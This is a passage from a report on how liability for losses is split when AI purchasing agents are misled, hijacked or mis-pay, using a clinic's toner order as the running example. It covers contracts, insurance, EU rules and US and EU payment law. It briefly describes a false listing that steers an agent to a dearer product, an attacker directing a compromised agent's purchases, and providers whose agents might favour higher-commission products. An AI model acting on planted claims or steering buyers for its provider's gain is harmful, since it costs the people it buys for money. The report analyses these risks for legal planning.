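An uncapped indemnity can also be worth little, because an attack on a shared supplier may harm all its customers at once. If 1,000 customers each lose $1,800, their claims come to $1.8 million. If every claim succeeded, a small software company with $200,000 left for these claims could pay each customer only $200. If it entered insolvency proceedings, secured lenders and the cost of the proceedings would normally be paid before the customers.

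A small clinic usually has to accept a large provider's terms or go without the service. Local law may strike down an unfair exclusion of liability, but businesses generally get less protection than consumers, and suing over $1,800 may cost more than it recovers. The clinic has more influence over a toner shop that wants its regular orders. With large providers, it will often do better to limit their access than to try to negotiate compensation.

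### Insurance

When a supplier cannot pay for a loss, insurance may cover it, depending on the policy's wording. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a manufacturer paid about $834,000 to a fraudster who posed as its supplier and sent new bank details. A US appeals court held that the manufacturer's computer-fraud insurance covered the loss. Other courts have rejected similar claims under differently worded policies.

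Many policies now cover this kind of deception separately, often up to a lower limit and sometimes only if the company called the supplier before paying. Some refer to an employee who relied on a false instruction in good faith, so an insurer could argue that they don't cover an AI agent's payments. The clinic should get written confirmation that its policy covers payments an agent starts without human approval.

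Even a well-worded policy probably wouldn't pay for the toner, because $1,800 is below the deductible on many business policies. Insurance is more useful when a thief could use a stolen credential to empty a large account.

### EU rules that push security terms down the chain

Three EU laws require some companies to demand better security from their suppliers or to report failures, but none guarantees that a buyer gets its money back.

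| Law | Current position | Whom it covers | Relevant duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Articles 28–30 | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Banks, insurers, payment institutions, crypto-asset service providers and other financial firms | Manage technology suppliers and include specified contract terms |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 21 | Member states had to apply it from 18 October 2024; some passed their laws late | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including healthcare | Manage security risks from direct suppliers |
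| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026; most other duties start on 11 December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |

DORA is the most specific about contracts. Article 28 leaves a financial firm fully responsible for its legal duties when it uses an outside technology provider. The firm must keep a register of these contracts, check providers before signing, and be able to end a contract if a provider shows serious security weaknesses. Article 29 requires the firm to consider whether it depends too heavily on one provider, what effects long chains of subcontractors would have, and how a provider's insolvency might affect the recovery of the firm's data.

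Under Article 30, every contract for technology services must cover data protection, service levels, help during incidents, cooperation with regulators and termination. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include access and audit rights, reporting duties and a transition period for leaving the provider. The article doesn't require an indemnity or set a minimum level of compensation.

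Suppose a European bank offers a buying agent that reaches its models through a router. The bank would need these terms in its contract with the router's operator, and the operator would have to get matching terms from important subcontractors. The clinic would benefit as the bank's customer but couldn't normally enforce those contracts itself. DORA also applies only weakly to free software such as LiteLLM's library, because the developer may have no service contract with the bank.

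NIS2 covers more kinds of business than DORA, but its requirements are less detailed. An organisation must consider each direct supplier's weaknesses and the quality of its security practices, including how it develops software. The directive generally covers a clinic in the EU if it has at least 50 staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The clinic in the toner example is probably too small, though a larger customer could still pass security requirements on to it. For banks and other financial firms, DORA's rules replace the matching NIS2 duties. The Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026, so its scope may change.

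The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties had applied for less than six weeks when attackers published the malicious LiteLLM release on 21 October. The act counts an incident as severe if it could introduce malicious code into users' systems, which fits that release well. If LiteLLM's company counts as a manufacturer selling in the EU, it would have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, and to inform affected users. The company probably does count as one because it sells commercial products, but the treatment of a free library connected to a paid service can be complicated.

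Small manufacturers don't face a fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, and the act largely exempts free software that isn't supplied commercially. It probably would not have covered postmark-mcp. Even if it had, the package's dishonest publisher would have been unlikely to report himself.

### How US payment law treats an authorised agent

Under US law, the first question is who had authority to make the payment. For a consumer's bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E generally treat a transfer as authorised if the customer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent then exceeded its instructions. The exception is when the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting payments made by the agent.

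Under the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct reasonably leads others to believe that the agent may act. If an agent with a saved card exceeds a $2,000 limit that the seller doesn't know about, the payment could therefore still count as authorised.

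Regulation Z separately lets a consumer dispute a credit card charge for goods that never arrived or differed from what was agreed. Mondaq notes that the merchant usually bears that loss. The clinic is a business, so it can't use this rule and depends instead on the card network's chargeback rules and its agreement with the bank.

US law normally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, even on a business card, though an organisation with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. Careless supervision can weaken this protection. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), a US appeals court held that failing to examine statements could give a dishonest employee apparent authority for later charges. The clinic's manager therefore has reason to read the card statements even if the agent keeps its own accounts.

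Business bank transfers usually come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted. If the bank and the clinic agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the clinic can still bear the loss from an unauthorised transfer. The clinic can avoid that loss by proving that the thief didn't get in through its staff or a source it controlled. That would be difficult if malware had copied the credentials from the clinic's own machine.

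Mondaq calls the division of losses between customers and banks "largely settled". This is fair when an agent buys too much, but less convincing when an attacker has taken over the agent, because the customer authorised the agent and not the attacker. Digital Transactions (2026) describes a bank that approves a hijacked agent's session because every credential looks valid. It finds no established way to divide the loss between the customer, the agent's provider and the bank.

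### How EU payment law differs

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the way agreed with the payment provider. A record showing that someone used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The provider normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss after a theft, or more in cases such as gross negligence. Business customers can agree to give up some of these protections.

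Suppose a customer approves a €2,000 limit and the agent pays €2,400. The customer can argue that their consent didn't cover this payment, and the bank can reply that the agent used the agreed procedure. The customer's argument is stronger if the bank received the limit along with the payment request. No court appears to have decided such a case.

PSD2 also allows some refunds for authorised payments initiated through the seller, if the authorisation didn't state an exact amount and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. This might help a consumer whose agent approved an open-ended charge, but it wouldn't help with a fixed $1,960 toner order.

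A new Payment Services Regulation is due to replace much of PSD2. The provisional agreement negotiators reached in November 2025 includes refunds for customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank, but those refunds wouldn't cover customers deceived by fraudsters posing as a seller.

### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest jointly published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, which warns that shopping agents could increase fraud, scams and disputes. In a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks call the present allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and complain that disputes don't involve every relevant party.

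A paper from six banks sets out five principles for purchases made through AI agents: transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. The most important proposal for buyers is that liability should reflect where a risk or error enters the purchase, as InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports. If a router changed a payee, its operator would then bear more of the loss than the shop or the bank. The banks also want records of the customer's instructions and identity. The principles are voluntary, and a later paper is supposed to explain how to apply them.

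The banks identify risks that don't require an outside attacker. An agent's provider might favour products that earn it a higher commission or require less computing. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* adds that agents might type card details straight into websites or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. These warnings are reasonable, although banks have a commercial interest in keeping customers on their own payment systems.

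Some banks have since put more of the risk on customers. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi, Citizens and PNC changed their terms in November to hold customers responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts, even if an attacker has taken over the agent. Citi's extra liability doesn't apply when customers use the bank's own AI tools. JPMorgan and Bank of America had already made similar changes, according to TechRadar. Bank of America also signed the six banks' paper, but the bank's terms are hard to reconcile with a principle that puts liability where the error enters.

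Several banks have also restricted agents' access. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America plans to keep its limits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. Liability may not be the only reason, since banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

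A bank's terms can't remove the rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. If a thief steals a consumer's credentials from an agent and uses them to transfer money, the consumer still has a good argument that the transfer was unauthorised. The Act doesn't protect business accounts, so the new terms matter more to the clinic than they would to a household.

### American Express's cover for agent errors

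American Express announced a different approach on 14 April 2026. Its Agent Purchase Protection promises to cover eligible customers when a registered agent departs from what they approved. The conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are fairly narrow:

- The customer has an eligible US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
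- The agent has sent American Express a purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
- The customer has started a return with the merchant, where possible.

American Express's cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges directly caused by the error. The company may reject a claim if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product, and can change the terms at any time. The cover is in addition to the ordinary dispute process.

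Suppose the clinic's manager approves 20 compatible cartridges at no more than $95 each, and the agent buys them at $98. The order exceeds a clear limit, so she would have a good claim if the clinic's card and agent qualified. If she had approved only a $2,000 budget, the $1,960 order would match her instruction. An order from a fake shop would also match her instruction if she had approved the item and price but named no sellers, although she could still dispute the missing delivery in the usual way.

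On its website, American Express described its cover for incorrect AI purchases as a future offering, although Kiplinger calls it the only card provider that currently offers such protection. American Express said that agent registration was still under development and that the full terms and list of registered agents were yet to come. Before relying on the cover, a buyer should check that it has started and that the agent is registered.

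### Four losses on the toner order

Suppose the clinic is in the United States, its agent has authority to spend up to $2,000, and the correct price is $1,800. The table shows the most likely result under the usual rules.

| Case | Amount at stake | Who probably bears it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shop, paid by credit card | $1,800 | The shop or its bank, after a successful chargeback | Whether a service that recommended the shop owes anything |
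| Choice steered by a false claim | $160 | The clinic, unless it can prove a claim against the shop | How the law of deception treats a false statement read only by software |
| Stolen card credential | $1,800 | The issuer or the merchant, apart from up to $50 | Who pays if an attacker controls the authorised agent itself |
| Redirected stablecoin payment | $1,800 | The clinic, unless it recovers from the thief or a careless supplier | Which party's carelessness counts, and whether payment law applies |

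If the shop is fake, the clinic still authorised the payment, so it can't honestly report the charge as unauthorised. It should instead dispute the charge on the grounds that the toner never arrived. The shop's bank normally has to cover the chargeback if the shop has disappeared. The clinic would have much less chance of recovering money sent by bank transfer, because its own bank followed a valid instruction. Any later charges the fake shop made elsewhere with the card number would be unauthorised.

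In a **steered choice**, a false claim about the $90 cartridge leads the agent to buy the $98 one, which adds $160 to the cost of the order. The clinic may have a claim against the shop for misrepresentation or for breach of the contract's ban on false statements, but it needs a saved copy of the listing. ConsumerAffairs advises buyers to keep their receipts, their instructions to the agent, and records of spending limits and approvals. A false statement made to a human employee can count as one made to the employer. Courts may well treat false statements made to software in a similar way, but few have had to decide.

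If malware copies the clinic's card details and a thief spends $1,800, the clinic should owe no more than $50 under the usual rule, provided it reports the theft and hasn't agreed to other terms. The bank may recover the money from the merchant that accepted the card. If the thief instead copies the clinic's online banking login, the clinic may bear the whole loss under Article 4A. The clinic could sue the software's publisher, but a free licence may exclude the claim, and the publisher may also be a victim of the attack.

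The result is harder to predict if the attacker never takes the card details and instead makes the clinic's own agent buy $1,800 of goods for him. The bank would see an approved agent using a valid token within its limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) makes the related point that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The clinic would argue that its agent had no authority to act for a thief, and the bank would argue that everything it could see suggested the agent had authority to make the purchase.

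**Redirected stablecoin payment.** The agent chooses the right shop but sends $1,800 to an attacker's wallet because the directory listed a false address. The shop hasn't been paid, so it can refuse to ship the toner, or demand $1,800 if the toner has already arrived. If the directory's contract promised accurate entries, the clinic could claim against the directory, up to any liability cap. If the shop's own compromised server supplied the wallet address, the clinic could argue that the shop should bear at least part of the loss, as in the disputes over diverted payments for trucks and cars. Those disputes involved people making bank transfers, so they may not be a reliable guide here.

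Payment law offers little help to a business that pays from a wallet it controls itself. Regulation E protects consumers, and Article 4A covers payment orders sent to banks, so neither would normally apply. More than half of US states have also adopted rules for digital assets that can let an innocent later buyer keep stolen tokens, in which case the business would have to pursue the thief for the money.

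In the EU, regulators treat some stablecoins as electronic money, so a company that holds and transfers them for customers may have duties under payment law. The company could still argue that the clinic authorised the payment to the address the agent supplied. If the clinic holds its own keys, it may have no payment provider to ask for a refund.
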